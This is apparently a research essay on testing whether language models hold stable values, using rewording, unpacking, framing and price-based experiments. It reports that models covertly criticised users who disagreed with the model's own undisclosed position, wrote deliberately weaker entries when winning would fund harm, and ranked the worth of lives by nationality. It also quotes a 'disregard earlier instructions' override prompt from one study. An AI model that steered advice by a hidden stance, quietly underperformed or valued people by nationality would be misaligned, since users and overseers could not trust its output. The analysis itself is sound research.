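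Noh and colleagues found that averaging the strengths of a merged option's members predicted its strength better than summing them. That would explain how adding a poor alternative to a good one can produce a weaker option than the good one alone. If the same holds for value questions, a model that likes the library and dislikes the pool might favor "renovate the library or the pool" less than the library alone, even if the wording made clear that the town could then choose the library.

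The researchers also propose a fix called CORE, which trains a model on the same questions with their options merged, split, dropped and reordered. The model is rewarded when the probability it gives each group of options equals the sum of its members' target probabilities. For the smallest model, CORE reduced the average mismatch between regrouped and original answers from 14.8 points to 5.8 without lowering accuracy.

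### A discount for crowded options

Another repair changes the last step, where a system turns scores into probabilities. Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, compare the system's internal representations of the options to estimate how many near-copies each option has, counting the option itself. They then subtract the logarithm of that number from the option's score. If the library appears twice, each entry loses ln 2, and the two entries together have the same weight as a single entry. This cancels the dilution completely if the copies are exact and the system scores each option separately.

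Ahmmed and Tuhin tested this on customer requests with four possible answers. They either added five paraphrases of one wrong answer or replaced it with six narrower categories. Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD scores each answer separately, while Laya-421M reads them all together. The table shows how often each model chose the right answer.

| Options on the list | Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD | With the discount | Laya-421M | With the discount |
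|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 96% | 96% | 88% | 88% |
| Five added paraphrases | 57% | 74% | 56% | 56% |
| Six narrower categories | 85% | 86% | 77% | 77% |

Ahmmed and Tuhin attribute Qwen's fall from 96% to 57% to dilution, but that can't be the whole explanation. Equal-scoring copies reduce the right answer's share without putting any other entry ahead of it, so some of the paraphrases must have scored higher than both the right answer and the original wrong one. Five extra wordings give a wrong answer five more chances to score high, and the discount works partly by lowering the scores of all of them.

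For Laya, the paraphrases also changed the scores themselves. On one question about a credit card's interest rate, the right answer had 91% of the probability and an option about finding cash machines had 3%, a lead of 3.4 in log-odds. Despite that lead, the right answer fell to 17% when five paraphrases of the cash-machine option were added. It would have kept about 79% if the scores had stayed the same and each paraphrase had scored as high as the original option.

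The discount could not undo this, so Ahmmed and Tuhin retrained part of Laya to process each option without reading the others. Accuracy with five paraphrases rose from 56% to 74%, but on the original lists it fell from 88% to 78%, because comparing options helps when they are all different. The researchers avoided this drop by using the retrained version only when the list contained near-duplicates. The benefit was smaller on a second set of bank messages, where the repaired system scored 72%, compared with 69% without the repair.

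The last row of the table is the most relevant to value questions, because a library and a pool are different projects rather than two names for the same project. Narrower categories did less damage than paraphrases, but the discount hardly reduced that damage. The discount is designed not to affect distinct options, so it would probably not stop "library" and "pool" from together drawing more support than "a public building" did.

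### No direct test on a contested issue

These studies of AI systems are mostly about classification, where one answer is correct and the others are mistakes. As of early December 2026, no study seems to have measured how firmly a language model holds a position on a contested issue and then split one of the alternatives. Combining the existing results cannot replace that experiment, because a confident classification may rest on clear evidence in the text, which a firm position on gun control or assisted dying doesn't require.

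*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) comes closer, because it tested preferences. Adding a third option that was strictly worse than one already on the list changed the log-odds between the original two. The models did worse on the rule that forbids this than on any of the other five rules of consistent choice in the study. But an inferior option is neither a copy nor a part of an existing one, so the result shows that the other options on a list can affect models' preferences, but not how unpacking an option would affect them.

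## What resistance to redescription shows about a value

Suppose a tester finds some issues on which a model keeps to its answer in every wording, and others on which it doesn't. It is tempting to conclude that the model has real values on the steady issues and none on the others. Laid out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. A value is about outcomes, not about the words for them.
2. So a chooser guided by a value picks the same outcome under every description.
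3. A language model does this on some issues and not on others.
4. So the model holds values on the issues where its choice stays put, and lacks them where its choice moves.

The conclusion makes two claims, but only one follows from the premises. If values always produce steady choices, then a choice that changes with the wording wasn't guided by a value, and anyone who doubts this has to dispute a premise. But even if every premise is true, a steady choice may not have been guided by a value, just as a badge doesn't show that someone is a surgeon in a hospital where the porters wear badges too.

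### Whether values are about outcomes

In this argument, "outcomes" has to include everything a value is about. For example, someone who values honesty cares about the words themselves, because a true sentence can still mislead, and someone who values keeping promises cares about what they do as well as what results. A tester therefore has to know what a value is about before calling two descriptions equivalent.

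To choose consistently, a person also has to notice that two descriptions are equivalent. Someone who cares equally about every life may still choose differently when two complicated tables of figures describe the same options, because they made an arithmetic mistake. Tversky and Kahneman's version of the invariance rule makes an exception for such cases.

Language models may have a more basic problem, which is that they can learn the surface of a choice from examples and miss the value behind it. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, give the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who explain the treatment options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that has learned only the surface pattern will recommend family doctors, when it should recommend any doctor who explains things well.

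Their experiment deliberately creates this kind of coincidence. A model reads up to 40 choices by one user, who always prefers, say, an AI agent that avoids harm and speaks formally to one that promotes justice and speaks informally. It then predicts whether the user would choose an agent that avoids harm but speaks informally or one that promotes justice but speaks formally. Nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B, followed the value in 30% of predictions. Telling them to follow the value raised this to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

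This is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. The examples fit both explanations equally well, so a prediction based on formality isn't strictly a mistake. The models, all of which are now old, were also predicting someone else's choices rather than making their own. But the design shows that a redescription test can't distinguish a model that follows a value from one that follows a surface feature if that feature accompanies the valued outcome in every version of the question.

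Models give steady answers on some issues and not on others. It is much less clear that wording pushes them less on the steady issues, because saturation can produce the same pattern even when the push is equally strong on every issue.

### Steady answers without a value

A model that had learned to answer "the wall" whenever a question mentions a flood would pass most tests of rewording, because nearly any fair description of a flood wall mentions floods. It would also recommend the wall if the wall protected 9 households instead of 900.

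Something similar happens with facts. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (September 2026), Joy Bose tested gpt-oss-120B for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. On general-knowledge questions, the number had no effect on the model's typical answer in any condition. On questions about invented quantities, the model more or less repeated the number, which may be sensible, since the prompt contained no other information. The answers to the general-knowledge questions were steady because the model had already learned them. A model could likewise have learned the standard answer to a moral question from the many texts that give it.

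Bose's results for the disease problem are harder to interpret. The gap between the gain and loss versions was 2 percentage points when the prompt didn't name the experiment and 62 when it did. Naming the experiment doesn't change how many people live or die, so a model guided only by the number of lives should have answered the same way with or without the name.

The model may have treated the study's name as a request to behave like a typical participant, much as an actor can play a murderer and still value life. The large gap therefore doesn't prove that the model has no values about saving lives. The small gap isn't proof of such values either, because saturation may have hidden a shift, and nothing in the steady answers suggested how far one added phrase would move them. Bose proposes giving the model the wrong name, such as calling a conformity task an anchoring study, to see whether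 its behaviour follows the label or the task. Nobody seems to have run this test yet.

The same study's version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment shows dependence on familiar content more clearly. The model judged the lengths of lines after several scripted participants had given the same wrong answer. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B gave the group's wrong answer 46% of the time. When strings of symbols replaced the lines, it did so only 4% of the time. A tester who kept the lines and varied only the wording could easily have mistaken the conformity for a general trait.

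A model can also be consistent by refusing to answer. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains about 115,000 pairs of prompts built from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. One prompt might ask the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes that they are a necessary part of economic development. Another model scores how far the two replies agree, from 0 for complete disagreement to 100 for complete agreement. A pair scores 100 if the model being tested refuses both requests and 50 if it refuses one, so a model that refused everything would get full marks without expressing any views.

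Refusals explain less of the results than that rule suggests. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest score, 68.8, and refused at least one request in 45.5% of pairs. Refusals contributed about 30 of its points, but the pairs in which it refused neither request averaged about 71, so leaving out the refusals would not have lowered its score. Some of the replies in those pairs stated only that the model lacked information. Even if every pair with two such replies had scored full marks, the remaining pairs would average about 64, compared with GPT-5's overall score of 26.4. Qwen3 235B with reasoning scored 57.4 and refused fewer than 2% of requests. The Claude models seem to have been more consistent than the GPT models when they answered, although Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation to refusals.

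### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to be steady without improving its judgement. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet did this by accident in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026). They hoped that rewarding good arguments would lead to good moral judgement. They took 156 dilemmas in which two duties conflict from four classic works of literature, and used a logic solver to check that no action could fulfil both duties. Google's small open model Gemma-4 4B wrote eight answers to each prompt and then judged them against each other, in both orders. Training made the model more likely to produce the kind of argument that won.

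They then tested the model on other material.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice that hedged instead of giving a direct verdict | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Advice that accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Moral conflicts in which the model sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
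| Fables for which the model picked the right moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training halved the effect of option order, but the model became slightly worse at interpreting fables and more likely to accept a user's framing. Training also made its answers sound more decisive, with "must" and "should" appearing much more often and "because" less often.

The number of replies that accepted the user's framing rose only slightly, by about 32 out of 1,391, and the model itself scored the replies. A larger model scored the same replies and found a rise of 4.3 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 7.0, so acceptance probably did rise. The study used one small model and trained each version only once. Neither kind of framing it tested is an equivalent rewording, because swapping the options changes only the format and a user's framing can add new assumptions.

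Part of the improvement in consistency may have nothing to do with framing. The model sampled its verdicts at random, so some of the original 14.3% would have changed even if the options had stayed in the same order. A model that becomes more decisive gives inconsistent verdicts less often, even if the order of the options affects it as much as before.

We shouldn't dismiss a model's consistency only because training produced it, since upbringing produces people's values and we still call them values. We should instead ask whether the consistency carries over to other tasks. Here it did not, because when the trained model compared pairs of arguments written by people, its preference depended on their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

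Examples in the prompt had a similar effect without any training. With four chosen examples, the original model changed only 2.1% of its verdicts when the options swapped places, and it sided with the storyteller less often. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model pushed to reach a verdict uses the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt. If they are right, training a model to pass one kind of redescription test could make it worse at another.

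### Shaky answers with a value

The claim about changing answers fails for a different reason. A model can hold two values that weigh about equally in a choice. Small changes in wording will then change many of its answers, even though it holds both values.

Two hypothetical models each recommend the flood wall over the library half the time. The first is torn, because every 100 households the wall protects add 0.5 to its log-odds of choosing the wall, while the library subtracts 4.5. When the wall protects 900 households, these cancel out and the log-odds are zero. The second model is indifferent and picks at random regardless of the facts. A frame raises or lowers each model's log-odds by 0.5.

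| Model | Wall protects 900, frame in favour | Wall protects 900, frame against | Wall protects 300, no frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torn | 62% | 38% | 5% |
| Indifferent | 62% | 38% | 50% |

The framing test can't distinguish them. Changing the number of households can, because only the torn model cares about it.

In the judging experiment in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a larger model, Gemma-4 31B, compared arguments that people had already rated for quality. Its preference depended on the order of the arguments in 16.6% of pairs when the ratings were close, but in only 2.6% when people strongly preferred one argument. In those easy pairs, when the model gave the same preference in both orders, it agreed with people 95% of the time. The model seems to have applied a reasonable standard throughout, even on close pairs, and to have wavered mainly when the arguments differed little by that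 standard.

A model can also give inconsistent answers because it does what users ask. VAL-Bench prompts specify which view to explain, so a model that explains both views gets a low score. But a good debating coach can do the same and still have an opinion. Pradhan and colleagues tested this directly in their November 2026 study of advice. They had six models choose a side on 220 contested questions, then asked each model to argue for each side in separate conversations. All six argued for either side at nearly full strength, and their arguments showed almost no sign of which side they had chosen. A low score on VAL-Bench is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks values, at least for models that readily write any argument a user requests.

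### From choices to actions

On this argument, a value guides a chooser, so it should also matter outside the test that revealed it. Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They asked five unnamed frontier models which entity they preferred in every pair drawn from a set of 72, and also asked them to rank 36 of the entities directly. The two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

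These preferences predicted the models' advice, although nobody had told the models to act on them. When a user asked which of two entities should receive a donation, the models' recommendations correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When a user had $100,000 to divide, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less.

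However, "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are very similar questions. Comparing the answers is almost a redescription test, so their agreement is weaker evidence about action than it appears from the numbers. The prompt also stated that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to follow their own tastes.

The results were much weaker when the models had to perform tasks. They answered reading questions for a user who would donate any winnings to a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. For one of the two that improved, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but these tests were too small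 to detect a modest one.

A larger test gave a similar result. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ranked outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries, by how much each of seven models preferred them. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit them. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other models compared the entries without seeing the promise. Entries written for a highly preferred outcome beat entries written for a less preferred one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

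The models could have written better entries, since those written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. The models also took some account of the sponsor, because they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent preferences should not count as evidence of motives.

That conclusion seems right, but a model can hold a value without working harder to promote it. A judge can rank two essays carefully without wanting either author to win. The preferences in these studies may be standards that a model applies when someone asks it to choose, and a well-trained assistant ought to translate a text equally well whoever benefits. A model may also not believe that the sponsor is real. The results show that a stable ranking of outcomes doesn't make a model try harder for the better ones, but they don't show that the ranking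 never guides its behaviour.

Even when a model's task is to choose, its actions may not match its answers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences from models' answers and used them to predict the models' choices in the final rounds of games, where there were no later moves to consider. The predictions were inaccurate, most consistently about how much money the models ended up with.

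The best evidence that a model's position has practical effects comes from advice. In Pradhan and colleagues' study, a user mentioned a question, said which way they leaned, and asked for help thinking it through. The share of replies that criticised the user's position one-sidedly was 46% when the user leaned towards the side the model had not chosen, and 16% when the user and the model agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not say it had a view of its own.

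In three open models, the researchers also found the pattern of activations that distinguishes agreement with a request from disagreement, and pushed it against the side the model had chosen. On a scale from −4 to 4, where positive numbers favour that side, the average reply from Qwen3.8-27B went from 1.29 to −1.76. Ministral 14B's replies reversed too, while Muse Glimmer's barely changed. An equally strong push in a random direction had no such effect. Pushing the agreement pattern made almost no difference when the models had to argue for an assigned side.

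A position can therefore influence one task and not another, so it is risky to predict a model's behavior on other tasks from even a steady forced choice. This also weakens the claim about changing answers, because Ministral has a detectable position of its own even on policy questions, where its advice follows the user. It is less clear whether that hidden position should be called a value, since Pradhan and colleagues define it only by what the model picks when it has to choose.

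### When a model should change its answer

A tester who counts only how often a model changes its answer will give the highest score to a model that ignores the question. If an engineer discovers that a flood wall would protect 90 households rather than 900, a model that values protecting people has a good reason to reconsider, and failing to do so should count against it.

In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) had four small open models rate 239 policy statements, along with rewritten versions, from 1 to 7. Some rewrites kept the meaning, for example by putting the sentence in the passive. Others reversed it by adding "not" or replacing a word with its opposite, so a consistent model had to change sides. The test counted staying on the same side after a reversal as an error, just like changing sides after a rewrite that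 kept the meaning.

Gemma 3 4B's ratings depended more on a statement's content than on its wording. They typically differed by 2.1 to 2.3 points between two different statements and by 0.6 to 1.2 points between two versions with the same meaning. Random variation between repeated answers accounted for only 0.2 to 0.4 points. When the model took a clear side both times, it still ended up on the wrong side in 3.5% to 27.0% of cases, depending on the type of rewrite. The larger Gemma 3 12B made fewer such errors, at most 19.0%, but it took a clear side only slightly more than half the time. Huang and colleagues leave unclear cases out of the error rate, so a model can look steady partly because it takes a clear side less often.

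Firmness can also make a model ignore what its user wants. *Right vs. Right* (2024) examined choices between two worthwhile values, and checked whether models changed their choice when the prompt favoured the other value. When the preference was only implied by examples, even the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, switched in just 44.1% of cases. That would look like admirable firmness in a framing test, but it is a defect in an assistant that is supposed to act on someone else's priorities. (The model may simply have failed to work out the preference, as the models in the Deep Value Benchmark often did.)

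A model can also hold a bad value firmly. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, rankings of whose lives to save, by nationality, were about as consistent as rankings of animals. If a model consistently values people from one country above people from another, making it less sensitive to wording would only make its unfairness more consistent. On a question where the considerations are balanced, a model that always gives the same answer may be more confident than it should be.

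A model still shouldn't change its answer because "900 protected" has become "100 unprotected". It should respond to changes in the facts and ignore changes that are only in the wording, and it can pass a test of one ability while lacking the other. A model that always answers "the wall" would pass a test of ignoring wording, even though it would also ignore the engineer's correction. A model that reacts to every detail of a prompt will notice the correction, but it will also react to the choice of verb.

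### What invariance is necessary for

A defender of the argument can keep a weaker conclusion. If equivalent wordings reverse a model's usual choice, and the model would recognise them as equivalent, then no value settles that choice, though several may still bear on it. This is useful to know because a town that asks the model for advice wants the facts about floods and libraries to decide the matter, not the phrasing of the request.

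Even this version allows the wording to have some effect, since a frame can shift a firm stance without reversing the choice. A value settles the matter only if the model's usual choice stays the same when the wording changes. The much stronger claim that the wording plays no part also requires the log-odds to stay the same.

The defender can also reply to the example of the memorised answer that a rule that reacts to the word "flood" will fail once the tester describes rising water without using the word, moves the choice to an unfamiliar setting, or makes the library the better way to protect people. If a model keeps choosing whatever protects more households through all of these changes, and does the same when it drafts the town's budget, it is hard to say what "it has only memorised the answer" would still mean, because the model's rule now tracks the outcome, even though the model may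 have got the rule from memory.

Some philosophers would ask more of a value. Ashkinaze and colleagues borrow Harry Frankfurt's idea that a value is something a person wants to want, not just something they want. A smoker may reach for a cigarette however smoking is described and still wish he didn't want it. By that standard, even a perfectly stable preference that responds to the facts and shows up in action could be a mere craving. None of these experiments tests whether a model endorses its own preferences, though testers don't need to know that if they only want to predict what a model will choose.

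Resistance to redescription doesn't show how strongly a model holds a value. A model may choose a flood wall over a library in every wording because it gives great weight to preventing floods, or because it gives little weight to either project but ranks the wall slightly higher. If it consistently chooses the higher-ranked option, however small the difference, its answers will look the same in both cases. Making the library a little more attractive would probably reverse only the weaker preference.

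## Measuring the strength of a value by redescribing the choice

To measure how strongly a model holds a value, a tester has to estimate how far the model leans toward one option, how much redescribing the choice shifts that leaning, and how large a change in the facts would shift it by the same amount. Nobody seems to have published a study that does all this on contested issues, but existing experiments include most of the steps.

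### Choosing the issues and writing the questions

The tester starts with a range of issues, from contested to settled. Public disagreement is only a first guide to where an issue falls in that range for the model. A short pilot will show where the model is nearly undecided, where it leans, and where it always gives the same answer. For testing firm stances, the best issues are those on which the model picks the other side a few times in a hundred, since answers that never vary leave almost nothing to measure. Two or three issues of each kind are too few, because the effect of a frame varied so much between issues in Huang's follow-up.

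The strength of a value must be measured separately, in a fixed wording, or the argument becomes circular. It can be measured with graded ratings or with choices that the model must act on. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they picked. They defined the strength of a model's preferences as the average distance of its estimated choice probabilities from an even split. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same kind of choice but also lets the model opt out, and gives opting out a value of zero. This distinguishes a task that the model favours from one that it merely disfavours less than the alternative. On a policy question, the opt-out could be "spend the grant on neither".

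Each issue then needs a flip pair. For example, the tester might ask "Should the town build the wall instead of renovating the library?" in one version and "Should the town renovate the library instead of building the wall?" in the other. For unpacking, suppose the town can choose a flood defence (a wall or a drainage channel) or a public building (the library or the pool). The tester lists the two defences separately in one version and the two buildings separately in the other, then adds up the votes for the parts. The two versions frame the choice in opposite directions, so the tester can analyse them like a flip pair.

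It also helps to include both a plain paraphrase and a version in which a fact changes, because the result from either one alone can mislead. *THEATRON* (2026), a benchmark of how well models maintain an assigned persona over many decisions, compares repeated runs, different wordings of one persona, and different personas. Changing the persona made more difference than changing the wording in 15 of 16 comparisons, but wording still had a detectable effect on the models' actions in 20 of 24 tests.

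People should check the versions before testing any model on them. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a blind check, in which nine clinically trained raters judged which of six beliefs each of 576 replies expressed, without knowing the intended answer. Individual raters chose the intended belief 79.5% of the time, and the majority chose it for 93.6% of the replies. For a framing test, raters could look for factual differences between two versions, with some deliberately altered pairs mixed in to check whether they are paying attention. They should also say which option the writer seems to favour, because the wording can hint at a recommendation even when the facts match.

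### Collecting the answers

Every option should appear equally often in each position and under each label. Randomising only the order is not enough, since the 43 models in a study cited by *GYROval* (2026) still tended to pick "A". Position bias can depend on the answer format. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5 mini favoured the first-listed option by 15.8 points when it restated its view openly, but the last-listed one by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no.

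Balancing the order of the options can hide a model's preference for a position. A model that always picks "A" will choose the wall half the time if the wall is "A" in half of the questions, so it looks neutral. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) calls this a position lock. A partial lock also distorts the results. Suppose a model leans towards the wall by 1 in log-odds but favours whichever option comes first by 3. It chooses the wall 98% of the time when the wall is first and 12% when it is second. Pooling the answers gives 55%, or a lean of only 0.2. If a frame moves the model's log-odds by 0.5 each way, the pooled log-odds move by only 0.13 each way. The tester can avoid both errors by calculating log-odds separately for each order and then averaging them.

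The tester should ask the model each question many times, in separate conversations, unless they can read its token probabilities, as *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) does with simulated purchases of nappies. Asking the model to state percentages measures something different, because the model then describes a choice instead of making one. Token probabilities save less work with a reasoning model, because they depend on the reasoning before them, which varies between attempts.

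The tester should also rerun the unchanged question, with the same number of answers, once near the start and once at the end. Differences between these runs show how much variation to expect from chance, as in the audit by Blandfort and colleagues. A gap between the first and last runs can also mean that the developer changed the model in the meantime.

### Margin and half-shift

For each issue, the margin is the average of the model's log-odds under the two opposing frames. The half-shift is half the difference between those log-odds, which is how far each frame moves the model from the average. The figures below are invented and assume 100 answers per frame.

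| | Issue one: wall or library | Issue two: library or pool |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the first option, frame in favour | 97% | 70% |
| Chooses the first option, frame against | 88% | 35% |
| Log-odds under the two frames | 3.48 and 1.99 | 0.85 and −0.62 |
| Margin | 2.73 | 0.11 |
| Half-shift | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Standard error of the half-shift | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The model keeps its usual choice under both frames when the margin is larger than the half-shift. This is true of its choice of the wall, but not of its choice of the library over the pool. The half-shifts are almost equal, even though the frame moved the percentages about four times as much on issue two (35 points against 9). The model's preference for the wall is safer because it has a larger margin, not because the model is less susceptible to framing on that issue. A frame would have to be about 3.7 times as strong to bring that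 preference to a tie.

But with only 100 answers per frame, the estimate for issue one is imprecise. The standard error of a log-odds is 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of answers and p is the share choosing the option. It grows quickly as p approaches 1, because the estimate then depends on a few rare answers (three in the 97% case). The true half-shift on issue one could plausibly be anything from 0.1 to 1.4, so these data can't establish that the two issues are equally susceptible. Reducing the standard error to 0.15 would take about 480 answers per frame. The tester would need around 700 per frame on both issues to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-shift on the firm issue that was only half as large as on the other.

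The margin doesn't measure strength alone either. In Huang's formula, the margin equals θ/s and the half-shift equals m/s, so both grow when a model becomes more decisive, even if its stance stays the same. The tester can avoid this problem by varying the number of households the wall protects and expressing both quantities in households. Suppose that protecting 100 fewer households lowers the log-odds of choosing the wall by 0.5. Then each frame has the same effect as a change of about 150 households, and the margin equals about 550 households. If the wall originally protected 900 households, the model should be evenly split when the wall protects about 350. The tester should check this prediction by giving the model that version of the choice, because the effect of each household may not be constant.

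### Testing the result on new frames and on behaviour

A margin may exceed the half-shift for one frame but not for another. The tester should therefore set some frames aside, use the others to predict which choices will reverse, and write the predictions down before running the frames set aside.

Tests that redescribe a choice should also vary the format around the question. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, tested OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developers trained it to deny being conscious. The model did so in 92% of answers when the prompt included a statement that it had no inner life. When Šekrst removed the chat template (the hidden markers that show whose turn it is), the figure fell to 48.8%, slightly below the rate before the model was trained to deny consciousness. The trained answer seems to have depended more on the chat format than on any wording of the question.

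Longer answers are another useful test. Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found only a weak correlation between the values five small models expressed in short tests and those in their long answers. Strength measured with one-letter choices would therefore not have reliably predicted what those models would write.

Tests of behaviour need to keep the facts the same, which is hard to do. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about general principles and then about specific cases. The probability of following a principle differed between the two by an average of 37 percentage points in GPT-4.1 and 36 in Gemini 2.0 Flash. But some of the cases changed the stakes. For example, one general question was about sacrificing one life to save five, while one of the specific cases involved sacrificing two. Wang and colleagues also object that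 a choice about an imaginary driverless car has no consequences for the model. Their own method avoids that objection by making the model do the task it picks.

If a value doesn't show up in behaviour, the tester needs to know that the test could have detected it. Zhou and Ackerman handled this well by including a direct appeal for effort, which showed that the judges could recognise better work.

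### Training one model to several strengths

Comparing issues cannot fully show whether firmness protects a stance, because the issues also differ in other ways. A tester can remove those differences by training copies of one model to hold the same stance at different strengths. One copy might learn from examples in which half of the answers favour the wall, another from examples in which 60% do, and so on. Each copy then answers the same flip pairs, in wordings that were not in its training. If the half-shift shrinks as the margin grows from 0 to 3, a stronger stance gives protection beyond its margin. If the half-shift stays the same, the margin is the only protection.

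According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), steering (adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations) changes the log-odds by a constant amount. A reasonable default prediction is that training a stance works the same way, so it will raise the log-odds under both frames equally and leave the half-shift unchanged.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have run this test with equivalent wordings and log-odds. The closest study is *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026). They took survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently, and built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They trained three open models on these sets, then tried to change how one of them, Llama 3.1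 8B, answered the party questions.

Models with a clear partisan lean switched their answers much less often than neutral ones. When a source in the prompt endorsed the other party's answer, models that had stayed neutral through two stages of training switched 21% of the answers that could have switched. Models that had leaned Republican throughout switched none, and those that had leaned Democratic switched 2%. When the prompt told the models to disregard earlier instructions and give the other party's answer, the neutral models switched 58%, the Republican-leaning models 2% and the Democratic-leaning models 14%.

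Saturation could produce this apparently strong protection. A model trained on evenly split answers is probably close to a tie on many questions, so a small push will reverse its answers. Liu and colleagues counted reversals instead of measuring shifts in log-odds, and both of these prompts were directed cues. They also found that models that ended up neutral after a Republican-leaning first stage switched only 4% and 7% of their answers. A neutral score means that a model sides with each party about equally often, and it can do that while strongly favoring one answer to every question. Liu and colleagues conclude that the score alone doesn't show how stable a preference is, so there is good reason to measure the margin on each question.

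Their results also help with choosing the training sets. On questions the training covered, the models leaned further than the data did. On other questions, the models' lean followed the data mainly between 30% and 70%, and levelled off outside that range. A tester should therefore measure the strength of each copy's stance instead of inferring it from the training mixture.

Šekrst's data on OLMo allow a rough version of the test, because the model's developers published versions from several stages of training. The table shows how often OLMo denied being conscious when asked directly and when the prompt first said that the model had no inner life. The last two columns are calculated from these rates.

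| Stage | Denies when asked directly | Denies after being told it has no inner life | Margin | Half-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before assistant training | 41.2% | 53.6% | −0.11 | 0.25 |
| After training on example dialogues | 44.0% | 96.0% | 1.47 | 1.71 |
| After training on preferred answers | 61.2% | 92.0% | 1.45 | 0.99 |
| Finished model | 58.8% | 92.0% | 1.40 | 1.04 |

The half-shift grew along with the margin, which is the opposite of what protection would produce. This result comes from one small model and one topic, and telling a model that it has no inner life is closer to a directed cue than to a rewording. The training may also have taught the model to accept whatever a user says about it, separately from teaching it the denial.

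A neutral control would help separate these effects. Wu and colleagues trained models on first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written from a belief such as being incapable or being worthy. They also trained copies on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events. In three models, the neutral training alone made the copies choose "worthy" replies 14 to 24 points more often. Without that control, the researchers would have overestimated the effect of training on the "worthy" belief. In a test far from the training data, models trained on the belief of being incapable were about three to six times as likely as those trained on the opposite belief to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they had previously answered correctly.

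Testers who can't train a model can create a stance by putting examples in the prompt. In *Political Plasticity* (2026), models' political lean increased steadily as the number of examples rose from one to nine. But a stance created this way may be more fragile than a trained one. *Open Character Training* (2025) found that when models were told to drop their assigned character, those trained to have it kept it better than those given it through a prompt or steering. So even if examples in the prompt don't protect a model from framing effects, training might.

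### Finding the price of a value

A tester can measure the price at which a model changes its choice, instead of how far wording can push that choice. Suppose the log-odds of choosing an option are a + bx − cy, where x is the amount of something the model values and y is the price. The model is then willing to pay b/c for each unit of x. A more decisive model has a larger b and a larger c, but the ratio stays the same, which is the main advantage of using a price rather than a margin.

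*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) defines the price of an inconvenience as the payment at which a model accepts it on the user's behalf half the time. For pain at half of the tolerance threshold, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude began to accept at €1 to €5 and GPT-4o at almost €150, while Mixtral refused every amount offered. Mixtral may give great weight to avoiding pain or follow a rule against such trades, and a price can't distinguish between the two.

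Prices also depend on wording. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred prices from models' choices and found that the prices changed with the order of the options and varied widely between paraphrases. Removing positive language from the description of one feature, access to a club, roughly halved what the models would pay for it. A tester should therefore find the price under both frames and report the gap, as with the log-odds.

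The payment should also affect only the value being measured. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) gave models a task in which coins competed with the content they preferred. The study acknowledges that some models could simply have been choosing between actions that paid more or less, and it recommends tying costs and rewards to a single behaviour.

### Making one option better by degrees

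If a model prefers saving ten people to building a stadium, it should also prefer saving twenty. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) builds a test around this idea, which it calls parametric variation. The researchers took 100 outcomes and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. Models then chose between each step and 30 fixed alternatives, with 20 trials per pair, half in each order. A model passes on a given ladder and alternative if it never becomes less likely to choose the ladder option as that option improves.

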